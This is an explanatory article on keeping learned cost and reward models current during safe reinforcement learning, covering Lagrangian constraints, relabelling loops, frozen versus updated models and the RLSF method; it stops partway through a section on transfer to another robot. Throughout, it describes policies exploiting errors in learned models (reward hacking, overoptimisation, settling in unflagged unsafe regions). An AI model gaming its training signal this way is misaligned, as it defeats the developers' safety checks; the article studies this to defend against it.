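# Keeping a Learned Cost Model Current as the Policy Changes: Relabelling, Active Queries and Adversarial Training

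## What is a learned cost model, and why does it go out of date?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. A robot's policy turns sensor readings into motor commands, and a language model's policy turns a prompt into a response. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures how unsafe a state, action or response is. The agent should then earn as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost under a set limit.

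Developers often can't write the cost as a formula, so they train a cost model, a function that learns from labelled examples to score how unsafe behaviour is. The labeller may be a person, a program or a larger model. Developers then use the cost model's scores to train the policy. The cost model goes out of date because its examples come from an earlier policy. Training changes the policy, which then reaches states that the examples hardly covered. The policy also tends to end up in the states that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

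### The constrained problem and the price on cost

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the problem in its standard form:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J(\pi)$ is its expected total reward, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the cost limit. The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still have some runs with very high cost.

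Most practical methods fold the two quantities into a single score, the Lagrangian:

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it sets how much reward the policy loses for each unit of cost. Choosing it by hand is hard. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated robot tasks and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. Developers therefore usually let the multiplier adjust itself during training:

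$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". The price rises while cost is over the limit and falls while cost is under it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) records this pattern in a language model, with a multiplier that climbed until the model's cost dropped below the threshold and then came down. The gradual movement comes from the small steps. For a policy that stays fixed, as *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the exact solution is abrupt: a price of zero whenever mean cost is within the limit, and the maximum price as soon as it is over.

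These methods have trouble even with perfect cost measurements. Stooke and colleagues note that the convergence proofs need the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so many intermediate policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. A learned cost model adds a different problem, because the update rule uses an estimate in place of $J_C(\pi)$. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training language models with separate reward and cost models, this estimate is a moving average of the cost model's outputs, so the multiplier depends on predicted cost rather than true cost.

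If the cost model scores a region of unsafe states as safe (false negatives), the policy receives no penalty for entering it, however high the penalty weight. Time spent there also lowers the average predicted cost. If that average drops below the limit, the penalty weight falls, which reduces the penalty for states that the model correctly scores as unsafe.

### Why developers learn the cost, and from what

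*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses self-driving cars to explain why the cost is harder to specify than the reward. The reward can be as simple as the time taken to reach the destination, but the cost has to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and everything else that people regard as dangerous driving. It has to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and people disagree about what counts as dangerous in some cases. Even a good formula might require too much computation to evaluate at every step of a detailed simulation.

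Labellers can supply the missing information with binary labels, safe or unsafe. In the method of Chirra and colleagues, the labeller watches a whole trajectory (one run of states and actions), then goes through it in segments and marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The cost model learns from these segment labels to classify single states. It typically errs by scoring a safe state as unsafe (a false positive), which happens when the state appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Shorter segments reduce this problem but require more labelling time.

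The other common signal is the pairwise comparison, in which the labeller sees two trajectories, or two responses to the same prompt, and picks the safer one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, write it for costs as

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C(\tau_1)-\hat C(\tau_2)}}$$

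The left side is the probability that the labeller prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. $\hat C$ is the model's estimate of a trajectory's total cost, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the model assigns a cost of 1 to $\tau_1$ and 3 to $\tau_2$, it predicts that the labeller will prefer $\tau_1$ about 88% of the time.

Costs of 11 and 13 would give the same 88%, because comparisons fix only the differences between costs. Solving a constrained problem also requires knowing whether the average cost is above or below a limit, so developers often collect safe/unsafe labels as well as comparisons. Li and colleagues treat a safe/unsafe label as one more comparison, against an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit with an estimated cost of zero. The probability that a trajectory is safe is then $\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$.

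The combination can still overestimate or underestimate costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a small calculation in which a response labelled "safe" is compared with an even safer one. With about five responses to compare, the many comparisons outweigh the single label and push the safe response to a positive, "unsafe" score. Li and colleagues worry more about underestimates. True costs often have a long upper tail, since a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit others, and the standard Bradley-Terry cost model tends to flatten that tail. On a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 20, a policy that met the limit according to this model had a true cost of 26.97, compared with 20.70 for a policy trained on the true costs.

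### Why accuracy on held-out data does not protect the model

Before using a cost model, developers normally test it on held-out data, which are labelled examples that they kept out of training. The result describes the model's errors on the states that the old policy visited, in the proportions in which it visited them. If $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, the gap between true and reported cost per step is

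$$\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\,\big(c(s)-\hat c(s)\big)$$

where $c$ is the true cost and $\hat c$ the model's score. Training the policy changes $\rho_\pi$. The gap can therefore grow enormously while the cost model, the true costs and the test result all stay the same. A cost model goes out of date in this sense: the world has not changed, but the policy now spends its time elsewhere.

For example, an agent can spend its time in three regions, and each step in an unsafe region has a true cost of 1.

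| Region | True cost | Reported cost | Reward | First policy's time | Trained policy's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9.9% | 0% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.1% | 100% |

The first policy spends 10% of its time in unsafe regions. On the states this policy visits, the model has a false-negative rate of 1% and an overall accuracy of 99.9%. A random test set of 1,000 of these states would contain one example of C on average, and more than a third of such test sets would contain none.

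The developers now set the cost limit at zero and train the policy. While the multiplier is zero, B gives the highest reward, so the policy drifts towards B. Reported cost rises above the limit, and the multiplier goes up. Once the multiplier passes 1, a step in B is worth less than the 9 from a step in C, and the policy moves wholly to C. Reported cost is now 0, so the constraint holds according to the cost model and the multiplier stops rising. If the cost model had flagged C, the multiplier would have kept rising until it passed 5 and the policy settled in A.

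After training, the predicted cost is 0, the true cost is 1, and the false-negative rate on visited states is 100%. The first policy, which had no safety training, had a true cost of 0.1, so training under the constraint raised the true cost tenfold. Relaxing the limit to 0.1 would not have helped, because the best policy under the predicted costs would then spend 10% of its time in B and the rest in C.

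The policy arrived at the cost model's mistake just by comparing scores, because C scored higher than every option the model had judged correctly. Optimisation selects errors in this way whenever an unsafe option earns more reward than the safe ones. If the model flags the option, the predicted cost drives the policy away from it, but if the model misses it, the policy keeps choosing it. The more such options there are, the more likely a miss becomes. If an environment contains 100 of them and the model has an independent 1% chance of missing each, the chance that it misses at least one is about 63%, and a single miss is enough to make the policy unsafe.

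Some errors are harmless because the policy gains nothing by exploiting them. If the unflagged danger had carried a reward of 4, the policy would still have chosen A. An error also matters only if the agent can reach it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out, for learned rewards, that someone attacking an image classifier can give it any picture, whereas an agent has to bring about the misleading observations inside its environment. This gives some protection with a robot, but much less with a language model, which can in principle write any text.

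A learned reward model can miss a danger that its training data rarely include. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), agents moved around a two-dimensional map that contained a trap. The baseline reward models learned only from real trajectories, which seldom entered the trap, so they did not learn that it was unsafe, and the agents that relied on them crashed frequently once deployed. Chirra and colleagues prove that any policy that is safe by their ideal learned cost is also safe by the true cost, but their proof assumes that the labelled data include every state. They acknowledge that in practice the policy moves into states that earlier rounds never collected, where the model is prone to err.

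### The basic remedy

If the model is out of date because the policy has moved, the obvious response is to follow the policy and collect new labels. The method of Chirra and colleagues has this shape, and most others are variations on it:

1. **Run** the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. **Label** some or all of those states.
3. **Retrain** the cost model on the old and new labels together.
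4. **Train the policy again** against the updated cost model, then return to the first step.

One pass through these steps is a retraining round. One round is enough in the example because the trained policy visits only C, so the first label reveals the error. The retrained model then flags C, and the policy settles in A, with a reward of 5 and a true cost of 0. If there were also an unsafe region D with a reward of 8 that the retrained model didn't flag, the policy would go there next, and one round would not be enough.

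The loop also finds C only after the agent has entered it, which is harmless in a simulator but may mean a collision on a real road. Labels also cost money, so Li and colleagues train their cost model on existing data first, then add small batches of fresh labels as the policy learns. On the navigation task, where the limit was 20, the fresh labels lowered the true cost from 22.70 to 18.50 but also slightly reduced the reward.

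### What carries over from reward models

Much of the evidence on this problem concerns reward models, which are learned functions that score behaviour and that the policy is trained to maximise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists as one advantage of human feedback that developers can keep adjusting the reward model as the agent's behaviour shifts. This evidence is relevant to cost models because, under the Lagrangian, the policy is in effect maximising $r-\lambda\hat c$ at each step, the reward minus $\lambda$ times the predicted cost. If the cost model predicts 0 when the true cost is 1, the combined score is too high by $\lambda$. A missed danger in a cost model therefore corresponds to an overestimate in a reward model, and a false positive to an underestimate.

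Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that when a policy is trained against a reward model that nobody updates, true quality usually improves for a while and then often declines, even as the model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. One defence they test is to train several reward models and use the lowest score among them, so that one model's overestimate cannot raise the score on its own. For cost models, the equivalent is to use the highest score.

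The direction of this effect carries over from reward models to cost models better than its size does. A policy gains from every extra point a reward model gives, so the pressure to find overestimates is constant. The pressure to find underestimates in a cost model eases once the predicted cost is within the limit, and a model that outputs only 0 or 1 can be wrong by at most 1 per step. However, a cost model can fail without a large error because the reward attracts the policy, as C's accurate reward of 9 did.

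In both settings, the policy avoids states that the cost model wrongly scores as dangerous, so it seldom collects the data that would show they are safe. The four-step loop is therefore better at correcting missed dangers than false positives.

### An early proposal for an active search

The loop relies on the policy to find the cost model's mistakes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research questions, contains an early suggestion for finding them deliberately. It describes the agent's relationship with its reward function as adversarial, because the agent looks for any way to score highly while the reward function is static and cannot respond. It proposes making the reward function an agent too, one that explores the environment for situations that the first agent rates highly but a human would rate poorly. A cost model's version of this agent would search for states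 that the model scores as safe but a human labels as unsafe.

The paper compares this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake examples and another learns to detect them. It reports no experiment, and it says the checking agent must be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. The paper also discusses the opposite approach, which is to train the reward function in advance and then keep it fixed. A fixed function prevents the agent from influencing its own reward through the data it generates, which is a risk in any retraining loop, but it can't be corrected later.

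## What happens when the learned model is frozen while the policy trains?

Two early experiments, from 2017 and 2018, compared a frozen model, which stays fixed while the policy trains against it, with a model that keeps receiving new labels. Both used small neural networks that played video games or controlled simulated robots, and the learned model was a reward model rather than a cost model. In both, some agents that trained against a frozen model found ways to score well without doing the task. More recent experiments with language models allow a cleaner comparison, and in these a frozen model sometimes causes a collapse and sometimes only slows progress.

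### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without access to the true reward. Their reward model learned from pairwise comparisons of one- to two-second video clips, and new labels kept arriving while the agent trained. On Atari games, the first 500 comparisons used clips of an agent playing at random. The labelling rate then fell gradually, reaching about half its initial value after 5 million frames. This schedule balanced the need for a good reward model from the start against the need to adapt it as the agent reached new states.

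Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one ablation, they gathered all the labels at the beginning of training. The labels came from a program that read the true game score, so they contained no human mistakes, and there were about as many as in the full method, roughly 5,000 on the Atari games.

The agents did poorly. In Pong, a table tennis game, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

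Christiano and colleagues blame the change in which states the policy visits. Labels from the start of training cover the states an untrained policy reaches, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximises this part can behave very strangely. In Pong, for example, an agent that moves its paddle at random misses most balls and seldom scores, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. A model trained on them would learn that missing the ball is bad, but little about scoring.

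A cost model could have the same kind of gap. A robot that can't walk yet will produce many examples of falling over and none of walking into people. If labelling stops at that point, the cost model has no examples to learn from that show collisions are dangerous.

However, the ablation doesn't show that freezing was the whole problem. The labels came from a poor player, so the reward model was narrow before the agent began to train on it. A frozen model with labels from every stage of training might have done better.

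### A finished reward model and a new agent

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games for 50 million steps each. In the main version of their method, the agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then trained on a reward model. The fullest labelling schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 before training and 6,300 during it. Each comparison used two 25-step clips, so the labeller saw at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. As in the 2017 ablation, a program that read the game score supplied most of the labels.

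Training consisted of 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, and the reward model stayed the same within each round. So even the agents with "online" labels trained against a frozen model, which the researchers replaced every 100,000 steps.

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside a changing model, even though the frozen model had already learned from the full set of labels, including labels on skilled play. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. The predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed, which is an extreme form of overoptimisation.

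Timing is part of the explanation. The reward model's totals usually matched the true score fairly well over stretches of 1,000 steps, but less well over 25. Ibarz and colleagues point out that an agent can exploit this in games where a slightly mistimed reward is useful. For example, if the model gives credit just before the agent picks up a key, the agent could approach the key repeatedly without ever taking it.

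Online labels can correct such errors once the agent uses the exploit often enough for it to appear in the clips sent to the labeller. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. In the online runs, the true score still fell temporarily at times while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

With a cost model, such a drop would be a period of unsafe behaviour, and its length would depend on how quickly labels arrive. The program labelled clips after every round, but when people did the labelling, new labels came about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. An agent could therefore take about 1.2 million steps before anyone labelled a new exploit.

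### Freezing or a change of agent?

In the 2018 comparison, the model stopped receiving labels at the same time as a new agent replaced the one that had trained alongside it. The labels followed the original agent's route through the game, and a new agent may visit states that the original skipped. The new agent could therefore fail because nobody was updating the model or because the labels had never covered its route. The three games with the worst collapses were also the three that Ibarz and colleagues had added because exploration is hard in them, which may not be a coincidence.

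Separating these causes would take two more tests. In one, the original agent would keep training after the researchers froze the reward model. In the other, a new agent would train against a reward model that still received labels.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained an agent alongside a reward model, froze the model and then trained new agents on it. In HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated robot learns to run, they kept the number of labels constant but varied how much the original agent trained between batches of labels, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. When the original agent trained for longer, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

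They suggest that a skilled agent mostly produces clips of skilled running, so the reward model gets few examples of clumsy movement or of the transition from clumsy to skilled. A new agent goes through these stages first. A reward model can therefore work for the agent it was trained alongside but work poorly for a new one.

McKinney and colleagues saw a similar problem in a small simulated world with two rooms, where agents earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents spent most of their time there, so the reward model had few labels from the outer room and sometimes scored states in it far too highly. Some new agents did better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. Averaging five reward models reduced these scoring errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the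 same with one model or five, so the problem was not visible in their performance.

These experiments show that changing the agent can be enough to make a seemingly good reward model fail. They don't show that this caused the collapses in Atari, and McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two phenomena are the same.

A change of agent isn't always harmful, either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a faulty reward function. New agents trained on the corrected, fixed functions reached near-optimal performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, however, performance deteriorated when training lasted much longer than the correction phase had. The paper recommends training a new policy for as many steps as the developers used while correcting the reward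 function.

If developers reuse an old cost model to train another policy, that policy may take a route that the labels never covered. Training the same policy for longer gives it more time to find errors in the cost model.

### Fixed and updated models in language-model training

Experiments with language models can avoid the change of agent by starting every version of the training from the same model. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) does this with a frozen process reward model, which scores each step of a task rather than only the result. The method trains the reward model on the starting policy's own attempts, then trains that same policy against it. With a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the predicted score on validation tasks kept rising, while the success rate peaked and then fell.

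Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, compared frozen and updated reward models directly. They trained two small language models on 10,000 maths problems. The reward model read the problem, a reference answer and the policy's response, and estimated whether the response was correct. One version of the training kept this model frozen. Another updated it at every step, as follows:

1. **Find a correct response.** A rule-based program compares the current policy's responses with the reference answer and picks one that matches.
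2. **Make a wrong one.** A language model rewrites the correct response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the answer is wrong.
3. **Retrain the reward model** to score the correct response above the wrong one.

With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy, average accuracy on five maths tests was 38.50% before training. Training against the frozen model lowered it to 24.80%, and training against the updated model raised it to 42.69%. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct showed the same pattern. Its average accuracy started at about 55% and fell with the frozen model to 38.91%, according to the paper, although the five scores the paper lists average about 29%.

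Around step 120, the frozen model's rewards jumped to nearly the maximum of 1.0, just as test accuracy collapsed. The updated model's rewards stayed around 0.5.

Before policy training, the reward model judged 89.42% of the responses in a held-out test correctly. The updated version stayed at around 89.7% throughout training, fluctuating by less than half a percentage point. The frozen and updated models were therefore almost equally accurate on held-out data, but only the frozen one led to a collapse. As in the three-region example, held-out accuracy was a poor guide.

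Hong and colleagues conclude that updating the reward model closes loopholes as the policy finds them. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the wrong answers used in the updates were made by rewriting correct ones, not taken from the responses that had fooled the frozen model. They also didn't test a reward model that kept training on older responses, so the experiment can't show that the current policy's responses were necessary.

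When Hong and colleagues dropped the reward model and used the rule-based program's verdicts as the reward, the Llama policy reached 42.19%, only half a point less. Updating the reward model prevented a collapse, but developers with a program that reliable could mostly avoid the problem by using it directly.

Training against a frozen model doesn't always lead to a collapse. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write video scripts. Another language model marked each script against a rubric, or list of criteria, to produce the reward. GPT-5.4, a larger model, wrote the rubrics. In one version, each request had its own rubric, which never changed. In another, whenever all eight scripts for a request got full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 compared the scripts and replaced that criterion with one about a flaw that some of them still had.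 The researchers also tested rubrics that were shared by all requests for the same type of video and revised five times over the course of training.

They also tried two existing methods for updating rubrics, RLER and MPO, adapted to the same task. The table compares the results with those for maths. Maths scores are percentages of correct answers, and script scores are out of 100 on twelve fixed measures.

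| Task and learned model | Before training | Fixed | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, reward model (Hong and colleagues, Llama policy) | 38.50 | 24.80 | 42.69 |
| Scripts, rubric for each request (Tian and colleagues) | 63.66 | 71.98 | 75.80 |
| Scripts, shared rubric (Tian and colleagues) | 63.66 | 72.81 | 73.89 |
| Scripts, rubric for each request, RLER | 63.66 | 71.98 | 70.37 |
| Scripts, shared rubric, MPO | 63.66 | 72.81 | 71.61 |

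The fixed rubrics improved the scripts by eight or nine points but then stopped being informative. Once every script gets full marks on a criterion, that criterion no longer separates better scripts from worse ones, and the policy learns nothing more from it. Updating the rubric restored some of this information, but updates can also do harm: RLER and MPO scored lower than the fixed rubrics. Tian and colleagues suggest that such methods may discard criteria that are still useful, although the developers of RLER and MPO might have tuned them better.

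The same paper contains the cleanest test of freezing. At the first revision of each shared rubric, Tian and colleagues split the training run into two branches with the same starting policy, random state and data order. One branch kept the old rubric and the other used the revised one. The branch with the revised rubric was ahead by 0.12 points after 5 more steps and by 0.79 points after 20. Only the rubric differed, so a change of agent can't explain the gap. However, the gap is small, and the test covers a short period and only one revision.

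GPT-5.4 both revised the rubrics and scored the final scripts, so the policy trained with updated rubrics may have learned to write scripts that GPT-5.4 scores highly, rather than better scripts. To check this, five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which policy wrote each one. They preferred the script from the policy with updated rubrics in 38 pairs and the one from the policy with fixed rubrics in 13.

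A predicted cost of zero for every response is the cost model's equivalent of full marks. It could mean that the policy has become safe, or that it has moved to a region where the cost model fails to detect danger. The trigger in *RARE* would prompt new criteria in either case, so it is also a sensible trigger for relabelling.

Developers can also leave the learned model alone and reduce its influence. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on a mixture of two rewards, one for the finished edit and one for the intermediate steps. With a fixed mixture, the step reward kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished edit declined. The agent kept gathering evidence until 44.1% of its attempts were cut short, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained only on the finished edit. Gradually reducing the weight on the step reward fixed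 the problem without any new labels. This works because the reward for the finished edit can still guide training. A cost model is often the only measure of danger in training, so reducing its weight could leave the policy with nothing to steer it away from danger.

### Where the corrections come from

Only some of the updates in these experiments bring in new outside information. In the Atari experiments, the labels came from the game score or from people. Hong and colleagues used reference answers, which neither the policy nor the reward model could alter. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, which also uses outside information because it updates a process reward model during training from labels on the final outcome.

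Tian and colleagues used no new human labels during training. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria after reading the policy's scripts. *DR Tulu* (2025), which introduced RLER for training models to do research, argues for updates because fixed rubrics "do not adapt as the policy explores new evidence or behaviors". Its new criteria also come from a separate language model. *EvoRubric* (2026) trains the policy itself to write both criteria and responses, with additional feedback on whether the criteria are valid and agree with one another.

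Updates from a language model take little extra computation. In *RARE*, replacing criteria for individual requests added 7.8% to the number of calls to other models during training, and revising the shared rubrics added 0.3%. Human labels on the same scale would cost far more than these updates.

But such updates can only correct errors that the other model detects. If GPT-5.4 scored a dangerous response as safe, a cost model trained on its scores would keep the false negative however often it was updated. The script-writing results don't test this, because the fixed rubrics never led to a collapse for the updates to prevent. Training did collapse in the maths experiments, but the corrections there depended on reference answers. Hong and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, since many tasks have no clear standard of correctness. Safety is often one of them, because someone has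 to judge whether a new kind of response is harmful, while a program can look up the answer to a maths problem.

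## How is a cost model retrained during constrained training?

In Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), Chirra and colleagues retrain a cost model rather than a reward model. The developers supply the reward function and the cost limit, and the labels show which behaviour is unsafe. The cost model and the policy train together from the first round.

### One round of RLSF

Each retraining round has five steps:

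1. **Run the policy.** The current policy produces a batch of trajectories, and the environment returns a reward at each step.
2. **Collect labels.** The labeller marks each segment of a trajectory as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, and as safe otherwise. To save effort, the labeller sees only trajectories with enough states that are new to the labelled data.
3. **Store the labels.** Every state in a segment goes into a feedback buffer with the segment's label.
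4. **Fit the cost model.** A small neural network trains on random samples from the buffer, which also holds labels from earlier rounds. It estimates the probability that an action in a given state is safe. If the probability is below one half, the cost is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
5. **Update the policy.** The cost model scores the new trajectories, and an algorithm called PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far one update can change the policy, and the Lagrangian version adds the self-adjusting multiplier.

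Labelling happens between rounds, so the agent never waits for an answer while acting. Chirra and colleagues chose yes/no labels because people give them more easily and consistently than numbers. They chose the "one unsafe state" rule because labellers would probably apply different standards if they had to judge whether a segment was unsafe overall.

The labels still lag slightly behind the policy, because step 5 changes the policy after the labelling. In one experiment, 100,000 steps covered about two rounds, so a danger the policy had just begun to reach could go unlabelled for roughly 50,000 steps.

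### From segment labels to the cost of a state

The labels describe segments, but the policy needs a cost for each step. The natural approach is to write down the probability of each label and choose the cost model that makes the observed labels most likely. A segment is safe only if every state in it is safe, so its probability of being safe is a product:

$$p(\text{segment safe})=\prod_{t} p(s_t,a_t)$$

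$p(s_t,a_t)$ is the model's probability that step $t$ is safe. The formula is correct for the labelling rule, but training on it fails when segments are long. If the model gives each of 1,000 steps a 99% chance of being safe, the whole segment's chance of being safe is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004.

If the labeller marks that segment unsafe, the label barely changes the model, which already gives the segment a 99.996% chance of being unsafe even though it rates every step as almost certainly safe. If the per-step safety probabilities are so high that their product is close to 1, an unsafe label can produce an update large enough to ruin the model. When Chirra and colleagues trained on the exact formula, the updates quickly vanished or exploded.

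They replace it with a surrogate loss, an easier objective that stands in for the exact one. It treats an unsafe segment as if every state in it were unsafe:

$$L=-\sum_{\text{safe segments}}\sum_t \log p(s_t,a_t)\;-\sum_{\text{unsafe segments}}\sum_t \log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Each state is given its segment's label. The surrogate loss is never lower than the exact loss, so a low surrogate loss guarantees a low exact loss. Training with the surrogate loss was stable, even when each label covered a whole trajectory.

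The drawback is that many of the "unsafe" labels are wrong. If a car drives safely for 999 steps and crashes on the last, all 1,000 steps get the label "unsafe". The method relies on those safe states also appearing in safe segments. For each state and action, the best solution is

$$p=\frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}$$

where $d_g$ is how often the pair appears in safe segments and $d_b$ is how often it appears in unsafe ones. Two safe states can therefore end up with different costs:

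| State | In safe segments | In unsafe segments | Estimated chance of being safe | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Approach to a difficult junction | 5 | 15 | 0.25 | 1 (false positive) |

The approach to the junction is safe, but the model assigns it a cost because early policies often crashed just after it. If a better policy passes through the approach in 20 more safe segments, the estimate rises to 25/40, or 0.625, and the learned cost drops to 0. But until then the policy is penalised for going there, so it may take another route and never supply those segments.

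Chirra and colleagues think this loop partly explains why the policy became too cautious in a test where the feedback buffer held only the last 100,000 steps. They suggest that the model forgot earlier labels, overestimated some costs and then never received the data to correct them.

### What the guarantee covers

A truly unsafe state can't appear in a safe segment, because its presence makes the segment unsafe. Its $d_g$ is therefore 0, its estimated chance of being safe is 0, and the model flags it. Under the ideal solution, false positives are the only possible errors, so the learned cost can be too high but never too low:

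$$\text{learned cost}-\text{true cost}=\text{expected time in wrongly flagged safe states}\;\ge 0$$

This inequality is why a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within it on the true cost. False positives don't invalidate this guarantee, but they can restrict the policy unnecessarily. If a policy spends 8% of a 1,000-step episode in wrongly flagged states, the learned cost is 80 too high. With a limit of 40, the policy has to avoid many of those states even if it never does anything unsafe.

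The guarantee assumes that the labelled data include every state and action. In a newly reached state, $d_g$ and $d_b$ are both 0, so the formula gives 0/0. A neural network still outputs a value there by extrapolating from its training states. If it outputs 0.6 for an unsafe state, the learned cost is 0, a false negative, and the inequality can reverse.

Retraining improves the coverage but can't complete it, because robots move through continuous spaces and no finite set of labels can include every state. A network also gives similar states similar scores rather than calculating the ideal ratio for each one separately, so a small unsafe region surrounded by safe states might still score as safe after the labeller has marked it. The proof shows which way the errors go when coverage is complete, which supports the choice of loss but isn't enough to certify a trained policy.

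### Results on simulated robots and cars

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks, with six training runs on each. They compared RLSF's average result with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true costs, which is a demanding standard. RLSF came within about 80% of that run's performance on 7 of the 11 tasks.

The table shows six of the tasks. In Circle, a robot has to drive round a circle without crossing two boundaries. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot has to stay under a speed limit. In Goal, a robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and in Push, it has to push a block to the target without hitting them. "Point" and "Car" are two simple robots. Where the limit is zero, the cost is the percentage of steps that were unsafe.

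| Task | Steps per label | Cost limit | Reward: true costs, best run | Reward: RLSF, average | Cost: true costs, best run | Cost: RLSF, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 0 | 45.26 | 36.42 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Car Circle | 500 | 0 | 14.34 | 9.37 | 0.84% | 0.54% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 0 | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Point Goal | 1 | 40 | 26.16 | 24.65 | 34.19 | 35.08 |
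| Car Goal | 1 | 40 | 27.37 | 24.28 | 41.67 | 41.25 |
| Point Push | 1 | 35 | 6.00 | 2.68 | 26.08 | 30.51 |

With the learned costs, unsafe behaviour stayed close to its level under the true costs, and most of the drop in performance was in reward, as false positives would produce. On Car Circle, where the learned costs were overestimated by a relatively large amount, the researchers raised the cost limit to compensate, and performance improved. Raising the limit is safe only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which developers can't measure without knowing the true cost.

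Two other methods that learned from safety labels did much worse on several tasks, although they received a label for every trajectory. On Point Circle, they were unsafe in 11% and 35% of steps. Neither comparison isolates the effect of retraining, because the paper doesn't include a version of RLSF in which labelling stops partway through.

The number of steps per label, shown in the "steps per label" column, affects how practical it is to use human labellers. On Point Circle, the labeller gave one label to each of about 890 trajectories. On Goal and Push, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so the researchers used a separate label for every step. Point Goal needed about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, or 7.9 million labels. At one label per second, a person would need 91 days without a break.

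The driving tasks also used a label for every step. In a simple highway simulator, a car had to change lanes, get past a blocked road, or overtake a slower car by using the oncoming lane. The cost covered leaving the road, driving backwards, speeding and getting too close to other vehicles. An untrained policy drove so badly that almost any longer segment would have contained something unsafe. With no safe segments, $d_g$ would be 0 everywhere and the model would flag every state. With single-step labels, RLSF had about as few violations as PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs, and far fewer than ordinary PPO, even though PPO's reward included penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

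In these experiments, a program produced every label from the true cost, so the labels were free, consistent and correct. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human labels would be noisier and call for a test with real people. The results so far show only that the loop can work with perfect labels.

### Moving the cost model to another robot

Chirra and colleagues also reused the cost models from Point Circle and Point Goal to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is harder to control. They had trained these models only on information about the surroundings, such as distances to obstacles, not on the Point robot's own speed or acceleration. The models stayed frozen while Doggo trained from scratch.

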